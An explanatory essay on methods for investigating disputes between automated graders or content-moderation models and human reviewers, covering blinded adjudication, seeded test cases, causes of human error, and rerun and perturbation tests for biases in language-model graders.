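A model is much cheaper than a panel. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid about 16 cents per proof to have Claude Opus 4.7 grade solutions to olympiad problems, and a fraction of a cent for the cheapest model. Human experts had already graded the proofs from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. Grayzel had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs and passed a proof only if all three did. This rule passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed and failed 76 that they had passed, for a total of 121 disagreements.

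GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier grade. It agreed with the automated judges on 18 (45%) and with the human on 22. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 60%. The sample included 25 of the 45 proofs that only the models had passed and 15 of the 76 that only the human had passed. Weighting the two groups by their actual sizes raises the 45% to 48%.

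The human graders were not necessarily wrong in almost half of the disputes, because GPT-5.5 used the same prompt as the cheaper models. That prompt left out the official marking scheme and allowed only the grades 0, 1, 6 and 7. Of the 45 proofs that only the models had passed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. A model that considered such a proof largely right but incomplete had to choose between 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. GPT-5.5 had the same instructions, so it couldn't correct this problem. Even when it agreed with the human that one of the 45 should fail, its grade differed from the human's by an average of 2.9 points.

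GPT-5.5's reasons often depended on a single technical question, such as whether a contestant may cite a well-known theorem without proving it. Competition graders decide that, so a stronger model's answer is no more authoritative than a weaker one's. A newer model might handle the mathematics better and still be wrong about the convention. Investigators who use a model as an adjudicator should therefore give it the full rules and the full range of answers.

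Choosing a model unrelated to the one under test also helps. Grayzel found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly less strict with proofs by another DeepSeek model than with proofs by two competitors' models, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A model can still be used to decide which disputes a person should examine first.

### Adjudicators who know which verdict is the machine's

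People can treat the same verdict differently depending on who they think gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers saw an exercise that deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh, and the rest saw one that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then chose a grade for the exercise.

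When teachers were told that an overly harsh proposed grade came from a colleague, their own grades were still 1.38 points away from the correct one on average. When they were told it came from an algorithm, they corrected it less, and this gap widened by 0.30 points, or 22%. For the lenient grade, the label made no clear difference: the estimated effect was −0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.41, which is too wide to exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

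The researchers suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh algorithm because they thought it competent. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both conditions, and they gave these ratings only after choosing a grade. The effect of the label is better established, since the researchers assigned the label at random. The effect appeared even in an easy task, where teachers could work out the right grade by counting the correct answers.

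In other experiments, people gave AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists underweighted AI predictions when combining them with their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people did the same in an online fact-checking task, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. These people were using AI advice rather than settling disputes, but the results suggest that an adjudicator could favour either the human or the machine. Because the direction of the bias is unknown, an investigator can't correct for it by adding a fixed allowance, and it is simpler to hide which verdict came from the machine.

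### Adjudicators with a stake in the result

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) used AI software to look for findings that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had left out of their reports. The software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their reports and found apparent discrepancies in 5,289. A radiologist employed by Oxipit, the company that sells the software, adjudicated first and kept 47 cases as clinically relevant misses. This radiologist could see the software's findings and its coloured marks on the images, but not the patients' earlier scans. One radiologist at each hospital then reviewed the cases from that hospital, and the two confirmed 35 of the 47 in total.

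The vendor's employee rejected more than 99% of the software's flags, despite having an obvious reason to side with it. The hospital radiologists rejected another 12, judging that the finding was not clearly present in seven, already known and unchanged in three, and not clinically relevant in two. If there was a bias in the software's favour, the second review removed at least some of it.

The more serious weakness is that nobody at the hospitals checked the 5,242 cases that the first adjudicator had rejected. That radiologist spent an average of about three seconds on each of the 5,289 cases and may have missed some real findings. Even if the hospitals had checked a random 300 of the rejected cases and found nothing, by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 52 overlooked findings among the 5,242, more than the 35 the hospitals confirmed. The study therefore shows that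 the radiologists missed some findings, but not how many of the software's flags were correct.

The hospital radiologists also knew that every case they received had already passed the first review. Including some rejected cases without identifying them would have tested both adjudicators. Ideally, neither the vendor nor the department under review would choose the adjudicator.

### A procedure for each case

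The investigator first collects what the adjudicator needs to judge the post properly, including the current written rule and the whole conversation. The investigator must also remove anything that would reveal who gave which verdict. This includes the words "machine" and "moderator", but also details such as a confidence score of 0.8731 or a neatly highlighted phrase, which would identify the machine. If the adjudicator will later read both reviewers' reasons, someone can rewrite them in the same plain style.

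The disputed posts then go into one list, in random order, with the sampled agreements, which also act as controls. An adjudicator who saw only disputes might come to expect threats, because in the running example 12% of the disputed posts are threats, compared with 2% of all posts. Including the 1,051 agreements chosen earlier lowers the share to about 7%. The investigator can also check the adjudicator directly by seeding the list with a few threats and harmless posts.

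Reviewers can judge the same cases very differently when the mix of cases is unusual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares two readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had flagged 34% of them. In a study where cancer was much more common, radiologists working without AI flagged 59%. They caught more of the cancers (84% instead of 64%) but also flagged more of the healthy women (33% instead of 4%). Part of the difference may have arisen because the radiologists in the study knew that no patient's care depended on their answers.

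Including a modest number of cases where the reviewers agreed may be enough to keep an adjudicator from assuming that every case is contentious. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) rechecked labels on short texts for the language-learning company Duolingo, sampling about two disagreements between the model and the original annotators for every agreement. At that ratio, 387 disputes would need only 194 agreements, but that would be far too few to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed.

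The adjudicator next records a verdict on the post before seeing either reviewer's verdict or reasons. Gao and colleagues also had annotators decide before they saw any model output. Seeing an answer first can make people put in less effort, as happened in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment when the AI's predictions were confident. The adjudicator also writes a reason that refers to the rule and to something in the post or conversation. "Seems threatening" isn't enough, but "names a time and place at which the author will hurt the other person" is.

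The adjudicator reads the arguments for each verdict only after giving a first answer, and then decides whether to change it. Suppose the post is "You're finished on Friday", and the adjudicator first calls it a threat. One of the arguments is that both people are playing in a chess final on Friday. The adjudicator finds their names on the tournament's website and changes the answer because of this new evidence. Without such evidence, a change may mean only that one argument was better written. Some of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts reported an error only after reading comments from annotators or GPT-5, and the researchers warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could have influenced them. Keeping the adjudicator's first and final answers lets the investigator count and examine such changes.

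If several adjudicators still disagree, they can exchange written reasons anonymously for two or three rounds. Schaekermann and colleagues chose this format after trying face-to-face and video meetings, where jokes about colleagues distracted the experts and the most dominant ones had more influence. Each expert had to cite at least one of the official rules for classifying sleep. The citations also showed where the rules caused trouble, as disputes were especially likely to remain unresolved when only some panel members had cited slow-wave activity, a pattern of brain waves typical of deep sleep.

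Finally, the adjudicator needs the option to answer "cannot be decided". This is different from calling a post arguable, because it means that evidence is missing, for example because the poster deleted the rest of the conversation. Cecil and Freedman's experts said in 12% of their judgements that they needed to do more research, and forcing an immediate yes or no would have hidden that. Gao and colleagues instead kept the annotator's label whenever a senior expert found the case unclear. That gives every text a label, but in a dispute between a machine and a person it would decide every unclear case in the person's favour.

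## Testing whether the human review failed

In the running example, the adjudicator's rulings show that the moderator missed 38 threats that the machine caught, and that the moderator flagged 48 harmless posts that the machine cleared. The rulings don't show why the moderator made these errors. The moderator may have been rushed, tired or badly trained, or may have seen only part of each conversation.

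The remedy depends on whether these errors were slips or came from process faults. A *slip* is a mistake the same reviewer would probably not repeat on a fresh look. A *process fault* is a flaw in the conditions of review, such as a truncated post or an impossible quota, that would lead most reviewers to make the same mistake.

Audits of routine work usually count errors without explaining them. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, ran software over about 13,000 chest X-rays and CT scans that radiologists at a UK hospital trust had already reported. The software looked for six conditions and flagged 330 apparent omissions. Two senior radiologists checked every flag, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed 63 omissions, 2 of the 69 flagged on X-rays and 61 of the 261 flagged on CT scans. Many of the other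 flags were unrelated to how well the radiologists had read the images. Of the 109 flags for lung nodules, 65 arose because the software didn't recognise the radiologist's wording in the report.

Bhatia and colleagues concluded that the radiologists missed far fewer findings than the 3–5% in earlier estimates. But at the settings used, the software's sensitivity was only 50–65%, depending on the condition. If it caught the radiologists' misses at the same rate as other abnormalities, the true number of misses would be roughly 117. It would be higher still if people and software tend to overlook the same faint findings. The counts also don't show whether a radiologist hurried or measured an artery slightly differently.

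### Traces in the data

Each cause of error leaves a pattern in the verdicts and logs that an investigator can look for, but something else can often produce the same pattern.

| Cause | What to look for | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | More misses when the time available per post shrinks | Busy periods bring different posts |
| Fatigue | The same person misses more late in a shift and recovers after a break | Harder posts arrive later in the day |
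| Rarity | Misses rise and false alarms fall as threats become rarer | The remaining threats are harder to recognise |
| Partial viewing | The missed evidence lies outside the part that the reviewer opened | Long posts are harder anyway |
| Unclear rules | Different reviewers stumble over the same clause | All of them had the same poor training |
| Lack of expertise | One person's errors cluster in one topic or dialect | That person gets the hardest queue |
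| Incentives | The verdict that takes least effort becomes more common as a deadline nears | Moderators leave the easy posts until last |

Fatigue doesn't always show up as more errors. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports two studies of airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs. In the laboratory study, 71 screeners worked for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Neither group became worse at detecting threats, though those without breaks reported more distress.

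In a four-month field study, screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. They caught fewer threats as a session went on only if they were viewing many images per minute. They also became quicker and sent fewer bags to be searched by hand. Buser interprets this to mean that tiring screeners become less willing to flag a bag, rather than less able to recognise a threat. The screeners could stop when they felt tired, and stopped after about 35 minutes on average, so the study may understate the effect on people who have to carry on.

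Comparing day and night shifts is a weaker check. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 radiologists. Reviewers corrected 25.1% of the daytime reports and 21.9% of the night-time ones, but the difference was not significant. The night cases may have been simpler, or the reviewers may have corrected fewer of the errors in them.

Rarity, like fatigue, mostly affects how willing people are to say "yes". The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which the target was present about half the time with searches in which it was present at most 30% of the time. When targets were rare, people said "absent" much more readily,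 but they were not measurably worse at telling targets from other items. The effect did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. In some experiments, miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40%. The average effect is probably somewhat overstated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

A rough calculation shows how much a change in willingness to flag can matter. In the simplest model, the moderator flags a post if their impression of threat exceeds a cut-off, and these impressions follow bell curves of equal width for threats and for harmless posts. A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5% put the centres of the two curves 0.84 + 2.58 = 3.42 standard deviations apart. If the moderator lowered the cut-off enough to catch 90% of threats, specificity would fall to 98.4%. The moderator would catch 20 more of the 200 threats and raise about 160 false alarms instead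 of 49, with no change in skill. Buser argues that the curves have different widths for X-ray searches, so the exact trade-off between catches and false alarms varies between tasks. An investigator still needs to look at misses and false alarms together, because a skilled reviewer who is reluctant to flag can miss as many threats as an unskilled one.

Feedback can change the direction of the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "absent" when people learned after each item whether they were right. They also describe experiments where people who categorised items without feedback did the opposite, widening a category to include milder cases as it became rare. A moderator who never hears about mistakes might therefore start flagging merely rude posts when real threats become rare.

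Some of the misses may come from mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for much of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers could randomly assign how often the target appeared but not whether people's minds wandered, so they can't rule out that something else caused both the wandering and the misses.

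Reviewers often view only part of an item even when the whole item is available. In *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports*, a survey at one hospital, 43.9% of physicians read only the conclusion of a radiology report or skimmed the rest. A platform can check for the same habit by comparing how far moderators scrolled with where the threatening words appeared.

In some review processes, reviewers see only an excerpt. Researchers preparing a systematic review screen abstracts first and read a full paper only if its abstract looks relevant. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) analysed 278,934 screening decisions from 25 reviews. They counted a decision as an error if it differed from the final list of included studies. The error rate was 10.76% overall and ranged from about 6% to 21% across clinical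 areas.

At least 74% of those errors must have been papers that a screener let through and the team later rejected. Only 5.48% of the papers made the final list, and at least one of the two screeners had accepted each of them, so wrongful exclusions can make up at most half of 5.48%, or 2.74 of the 10.76 percentage points. Letting a paper through is often sensible when its abstract leaves out a detail, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may not be the screener's fault. Their figures leave out any relevant paper that both screeners rejected, because nobody read it again.

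Tools that choose what a reviewer sees can add to the problem. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers using a full source document, selected passages or a language model's support. Those with the full document took longest. Those with the language model's support trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers, although 30% of the AI's answers were wrong in every group.

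Evidence on expertise is harder to interpret. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* reports that screeners' sensitivity ranged from 47% to 90% across three earlier studies, whose reviewers included both students and experienced researchers. The studies also covered different topics, so experience may not explain the range. Years in the job can also be a misleading measure of expertise. Among the 14 junior radiologists, those with three years' experience had 15% of their night reports corrected, compared with 36% for those with more than ten years, though one or two people could account for the difference. It's more informative to check whether a moderator's errors cluster in, say, posts in one dialect, and whether colleagues who speak that dialect avoid them.

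Incentives matter most when one verdict takes less effort than the other. If clearing a post takes one click and flagging it requires a written reason, a moderator with an hourly quota has a motive to clear. Rewards can help, but their effect is limited. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of rare ones, but rarity affected people's searches more than reward did.

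People also check less when they expect to find few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models someone who checks AI output until further checking is no longer worth the time. In a simple version of the model, where the chance of missing an error shrinks exponentially with checking time, someone who believes the AI's error rate is a third of its true value will miss up to three times as many errors as someone who knows the true rate. A moderator who has heard that the machine "catches nearly everything" may check too little for the same reason.

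An investigator can test these explanations in four ways, from weakest to strongest: plotting errors against review time, inserting seeded cases, having the same person review items again, and assigning time limits at random.

### Plotting errors against review time

The platform already has the data for this test. The investigator sorts the moderator's verdicts by how long each post was open and compares the error rates. If the moderator misses things because of hurrying, the quickest verdicts should have the highest error rate.

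Hard items spoil the comparison, because people spend longer on them and still get more of them wrong. Suppose half of the threats are obvious and half are veiled, and the moderator hurries half the time:

| Threat | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 12 seconds, 5% missed | 6 seconds, 10% missed |
| Veiled | 40 seconds, 30% missed | 20 seconds, 50% missed |

Hurrying makes the moderator worse at catching both obvious and veiled threats. But the moderator misses 7.5% of the obvious threats, which all take under 15 seconds to read, and 40% of the veiled ones, which all take longer. The plot of misses against reading time would therefore make slow reading look like the cause of mistakes.

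AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a study that may have had this problem. Stefan Lazic, a London radiologist, took 57 scans on which a colleague had overlooked something. He compared each with a scan of the same type and body part that the same colleague had reported correctly at a similar time of day. The CT scans took 25.8 minutes to report on average with errors and 25.0 without, and the X-rays took 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Lazic found no significant difference, but he had not matched the scans on difficulty, and a rushed reading of a hard scan can take as long as a careful reading of an easy one. There were also only 27 CT scans in each group, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 8 minutes less for the scans with errors to 10 minutes more.

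Items that reviewers clear vary less in difficulty, so comparing the time spent on those items reduces the problem. *Computed tomographic colonography* made this comparison for radiologists looking for polyps on CT scans of the bowel. Each 16% increase in the time they spent on scans they called normal was associated with a 1% increase in their overall polyp detection rate. But the slower radiologists may have been more skilled, so the study doesn't show that a fast radiologist would improve by slowing down.

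Logged time is also an unreliable measure of attention. A post may stay open while the moderator is away from the screen. Dewis and colleagues found that people took longer to say "absent" when their minds were wandering, so some of the longest times may come from moderators who were paying the least attention.

Counting errors per shift is no better. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports a link between reading volume and errors for brain and spine scans, but someone who reads more scans has more chances to make a mistake even if the error rate stays the same.

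### Inserting seeded cases

Seeded cases let the investigator control the difficulty. Airports use them continuously. Software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reports a threat, and then tells the screener it was a test.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million of these seeds, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate on seeds was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The screeners found 79% of the real items but a larger share of the seeds. Seeds are therefore better for comparing reviewers with each other or over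 time than for estimating how many real threats get through.

A handful of seeds is too few to rank individual reviewers. The *reliability* of a set of seeds is the share of the variation in reviewers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. If one set has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as large has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). About 100 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, so 50 would give 0.54 and 200 would give 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Telling reviewers apart takes more seeds when nearly everyone catches them. In the last half-year of the study, when average detection was above 90%, reaching 0.7 took 189 seeds.

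Even 100 seeded threats leave a good deal of uncertainty about one moderator's catch rate. If the moderator catches 80 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

The seeds also have to look like ordinary items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report that screeners judged 34% of a sample of seeded images to have visible artefacts or show an unrealistic scene. A screener who notices an artefact can pass the test without recognising the weapon. A seeded threat on the platform therefore needs a believable account, date and replies.

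Some of the seeds should be harmless, or a moderator who flagged everything would get a perfect score. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) asked people to check AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors and some without. Participants were generally less accurate on the tasks with planted errors, as one would expect if people tend to accept what they are given. A single accuracy score for all the tasks would have hidden this difference.

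Seeding can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers and feedback to every 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary ones. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each target appeared among the seeds. A platform that seeds only explicit death threats may therefore get better at catching those but learn little about veiled ones. If it stops seeding, its moderators may do worse than their results on the seeds suggested.

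Seeds can help identify the cause of errors if the investigator varies where they appear. Placing similar seeds at random in the first and last hours of a shift tests for fatigue, even if harder posts arrive later. Placing the threatening sentence at random at the top of a long post or below the "read more" link tests whether reviewers read only part of it. But somebody has to choose the seeds, so they can't reveal a threat that nobody involved knows how to recognise, such as one in unfamiliar slang.

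### Having the same person review again

In a repeat review, the moderator rejudges the posts they got wrong, without a time limit and without knowing the first verdict or why the posts have come back. A gap of several weeks makes the moderator less likely to remember them. The investigator also mixes in posts that the moderator judged correctly, including enough harmless ones to keep threats uncommon.

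Suppose the moderator now flags 30 of the 38 missed threats. This result suggests that most of the misses were slips, but it doesn't show whether time pressure caused them. Someone with an 80% chance of catching any threat on any occasion would catch about 30 of the 38 on a second try, even at the original speed. If the moderator flagged only 5 of the 38, most of the misses would have a more lasting cause, such as a misreading of the rule.

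For comparison, the moderator also needs to re-review posts they originally got right. If they reverse many of those too, the second set of verdicts may be no more accurate than the first. Some reversals are normal, especially on contested items, as Grossman's recheck of her own rulings showed.

A repeat review also changes more than the time available. The moderator no longer has a queue waiting, may be fresher and probably suspects a test. To isolate the effect of time, the investigator has to vary only that.

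### Assigning time at random

If reviewers get a short or long time limit at random, hard and easy items will be spread about evenly between the two limits. A difference in error rates too large to be due to chance must then come from the time limit.

In a small experiment at a teaching hospital, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, twice as fast. They had major misses in 6 of the 60 scans at normal speed (10%) and in 16 of the 60 at double speed (27%). Four of the five did worse at double speed. The researchers assigned the scans at random, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the increase. With so few scans, though, the true increase could plausibly be from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports the criticism that many articles on reading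 speed rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. Doubling someone's speed is also a much bigger change than most workplaces would make at once.

When reviewers can see the machine's verdict, time pressure may hide disagreements instead of creating them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had 28 participants assess pathology images with AI advice, with and without time pressure. An index of how far they moved towards the AI's answer rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. That would improve their answers when the AI was right and harm them when it was wrong. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance as established enough to test a new measure of reliance against it. It gives 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build a web application with AI tools, and expects a valid measure to be higher for the one-hour group. A platform that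 shows its moderators the machine's verdict shouldn't assume that fewer disagreements during busy hours mean better reviewing.

For the moderation queue, an invented trial might involve 20 moderators working 20 shifts each. For every moderator, a computer picks ten shifts at random with the usual limit of 15 seconds per post and gives the other ten a limit of 45 seconds. All shifts last the same number of hours, so the slower ones simply cover fewer posts. Each shift includes 2 seeded threats and 10 seeded harmless posts, which gives these totals:

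| | 15 seconds | 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded threats caught | 320 of 400 (80%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Seeded harmless posts flagged | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 11 of 2,000 (0.55%) |

The extra time raises sensitivity by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15. False alarms hardly change, so the moderators seem to have become better at recognising threats rather than just more willing to flag posts. The interval treats all verdicts as independent, which isn't quite right because each moderator gives many of them. The investigator therefore also compares each moderator's detection rates with and without the extra time. If 15 moderators do better with more time, 3 do worse and 2 do the same, a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

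The investigator should compare the shifts by the limit assigned, even if some moderators didn't use all their time. Sorting them by time spent would bring back the problem of hard posts, which take longer to review. The investigator can still use the logs to check whether the limits changed how long moderators spent on each post. If they spent 12 seconds under either limit, the trial doesn't show whether spending longer would help.

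In the batch of 10,000 posts, the moderator missed 40 threats, including 2 that the machine also missed. The trial suggests that a limit of 45 seconds would have prevented about 20 of those misses (between 10 and 30). The other 20 or so need a different explanation. Allowing 30 more seconds for every post could take up to 83 hours, or about four hours for each extra threat caught. The platform could instead spend the extra time only on the 331 posts that the machine flagged and the moderator cleared. That would take less than three hours and cover 38 of the 40 missed threats. The trial doesn't show how many of them a second look would recover, because it tested first looks by people who didn't know whether the machine had flagged the post.

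### Correcting the reviewer or the process

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* separates the radiologist's own causes of error, such as lack of knowledge or faulty reasoning, from causes in the working environment, such as staff shortages, poor equipment and repetitive work. To see which applies, an investigator can give the missed posts to the reviewer's colleagues under the original conditions, with the same time limit and the same view of the conversation.

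Suppose three colleagues each catch 80% of threats and their errors are independent. The chance that all three miss a particular threat is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so on average they would all miss fewer than one of the 38 missed threats. If all three miss the same nine, independent errors can't account for it. The nine may be unusually hard, so the investigator reads them to see what they have in common. If most use a slang term that the manual doesn't mention, the platform should update the manual. If the screen hid the threatening part of the thread, the platform should change the screen. Disciplining or replacing the moderator wouldn't help, because other moderators would miss the same posts.

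If the colleagues catch a threat that the moderator misses twice, the moderator probably lacks some knowledge or interprets the rule differently. Training on that point may fix this, or the platform can send such posts to someone else.

Training does little to prevent slips, because the moderator already knows the right answer. A second reviewer helps more, since two people seldom slip on the same item. In a trial where 280 volunteers screened abstracts, single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant ones and pairs missed 2.5%. If the volunteers' errors had been fully independent, pairs would have missed 1.8%. Adding a second screener also lowered the share of irrelevant abstracts correctly rejected, from 79% to 69%.

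Misses caused by rarity are harder to prevent. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect in experiments, including making people wait before answering, showing them half of the display at a time and pointing out areas they hadn't looked at. Telling moderators to be more careful is unlikely to work better. There is more evidence for regularly adding seeds that resemble the real threats, but most of it comes from students looking for letters on a screen.

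## Testing whether the machine failed

In the running example, the machine flagged 293 harmless posts that the moderator cleared, and missed 8 threats that the moderator flagged. An investigator can test a machine more thoroughly than a person, because the machine can classify the same post a hundred times without getting tired or remembering its earlier results.

The tests need the same model version, prompt and settings that produced the disputed verdicts, because a newer version may in effect be a different reviewer. Much of the recent evidence comes from academic peer review, where researchers have language models assess papers that people have also reviewed. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, compared versions of the same models on papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62% a rating on the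 "accept" side, and Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave 10%. No paper moved from "reject" to "accept" under the newer version.

### Running the machine again on the same item

The simplest test is to rerun the machine on the posts it got wrong, each time in a fresh session. Suppose ten reruns of each of the 293 false alarms give these results:

| Flags in ten reruns | Posts | Likely explanation |
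|---|---|---|
| 10 | 205 | A systematic fault |
| 6–9 | 38 | A systematic fault, with some noise |
| 1–5 | 40 | Noise, or a post close to the machine's cut-off |
| 0 | 10 | A rare slip, or a difference between the original run and the reruns |

When the machine's verdict keeps changing, the investigator looks at the post. If the adjudicator found it arguable, two moderators might well disagree about it too. If the post is clearly harmless, the machine is unreliable on posts of that kind.

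Flagging a post only if at least six of ten runs flag it would remove 50 of these false alarms and leave 243. It would also reverse some verdicts that were right by luck the first time, so the investigator should rerun a sample of the machine's correct verdicts too. Even after ten identical verdicts, the machine could still have up to a 26% chance of giving the other answer on any one run. Thirty would bring that limit below 10%.

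In *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues at the University of Auckland had language models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave all ten reviews the same score for 56.5% of the papers. Two other models did so for just over 30%.

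This standard is strict because one different score among ten counts as a failure. If each paper's score only moves between two neighbouring values, the 56.5% figure implies that any two runs would give the same score to between 78% and 90% of papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. A one-point change affects the verdict only if the cut-off lies between the two scores.

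An automated reviewer can be consistent and still be wrong. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues had six AI reviewers rate 150 ICLR submissions in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), reviewing each version of a paper twice. The two most consistent were Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 when asked only for a rating. Their two ratings of the same version differed in 5% and 6% of cases, respectively. Yet Jev rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better and Sonnet rated 17% that high, so they gave opposite verdicts on at least 82% of the papers. The conference had accepted 27.4% of submissions the year before.

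Averaging many runs removes noise but leaves a systematic fault in place. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Averaging two runs improved its ranking of papers, raising the correlation from 0.40 to 0.46. But with a fixed cut-off for rejection, its kappa stayed at about 0.05 however many runs the researchers averaged. Moving the cut-off so that the model rejected the right share of papers raised kappa to 0.29 with a single run. The main fault was the position of the scores relative to the cut-off, which is easy to correct.

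### Changes that should not matter

In a *perturbation test*, the investigator changes something that should not matter under the rules and checks whether the verdict changes. On the platform, the investigator might correct a typo or replace one first name with another. As in the swap test, reruns of the unchanged posts show how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

Leysen and colleagues ran a test of this kind by replacing only the statement in which authors disclose how they used AI. Across 23,652 reviews, statements that AI had helped with writing, coding or research made no significant difference compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. When the models gave only a rating, a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments lowered Gemini 4 Argon's rating by 0.48 points on a ten-point scale and Sonnet's by 0.19.

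The smaller penalty changed at least as many verdicts. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best 27.4% of papers, then added the statement about the AI agent to one accepted paper at a time. Compared with reviewing the paper again without the statement, adding it caused Sonnet to reject another 18% of the papers it had accepted and Argon another 16%. Investigators should therefore count changed verdicts as well as measure the average change in score.

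Whether this is a fault depends on whether the statement should matter. A reviewer might reasonably be warier of experiments that an AI planned and ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that the models lowered their ratings without checking the code or data. The investigator should decide which changes are irrelevant under the written rule before seeing the results, to avoid this argument later. For example, a poster's first name is irrelevant to whether a post is a threat, but their earlier messages to the same person might be relevant.

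Changes in wording alone often affect scores. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 measures of review quality, scored by language models, on 4,044 rewrites of 674 human peer reviews, all meant to preserve the meaning. Scores on most of the measures shifted detectably, and comparatively few measures were stable enough for the shift not to matter in practice. Someone has to check that the rewrites mean the same thing, because a rewrite that softens a threat may deserve a different verdict.

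The test also needs enough items to distinguish a real shift from noise. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had each model review each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of ratings for the same paper was about 0.5 points for the steadier models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A half-point shift on one paper is therefore weak evidence, but the same average shift over hundreds of papers would be convincing.

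### Known biases of language-model graders

Several biases are common enough to test for routinely:

| Possible bias | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | Show the same two answers in both orders |
| Length | Add sentences that only repeat what the answer already contains |
| Own style | Have a different model reword the answer without changing its content |
| Author label | Change only the stated author |
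| Confident tone | Replace "may" with "does", and the reverse |

Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and for 24 pairs it picks whichever answer comes first. Its verdicts on those 24 depend on position, so the investigator can treat them as ties. The order of the options or examples in the prompt can similarly affect a grader that gives single yes-or-no verdicts.

Guo cites evidence from controlled tests that language-model graders favour answers because of their position and length, and favour text they wrote themselves. Leysen and colleagues mention familiarity as one possible reason a model prefers its own text. If that is the reason, the model might also favour a person who writes in a similar style.

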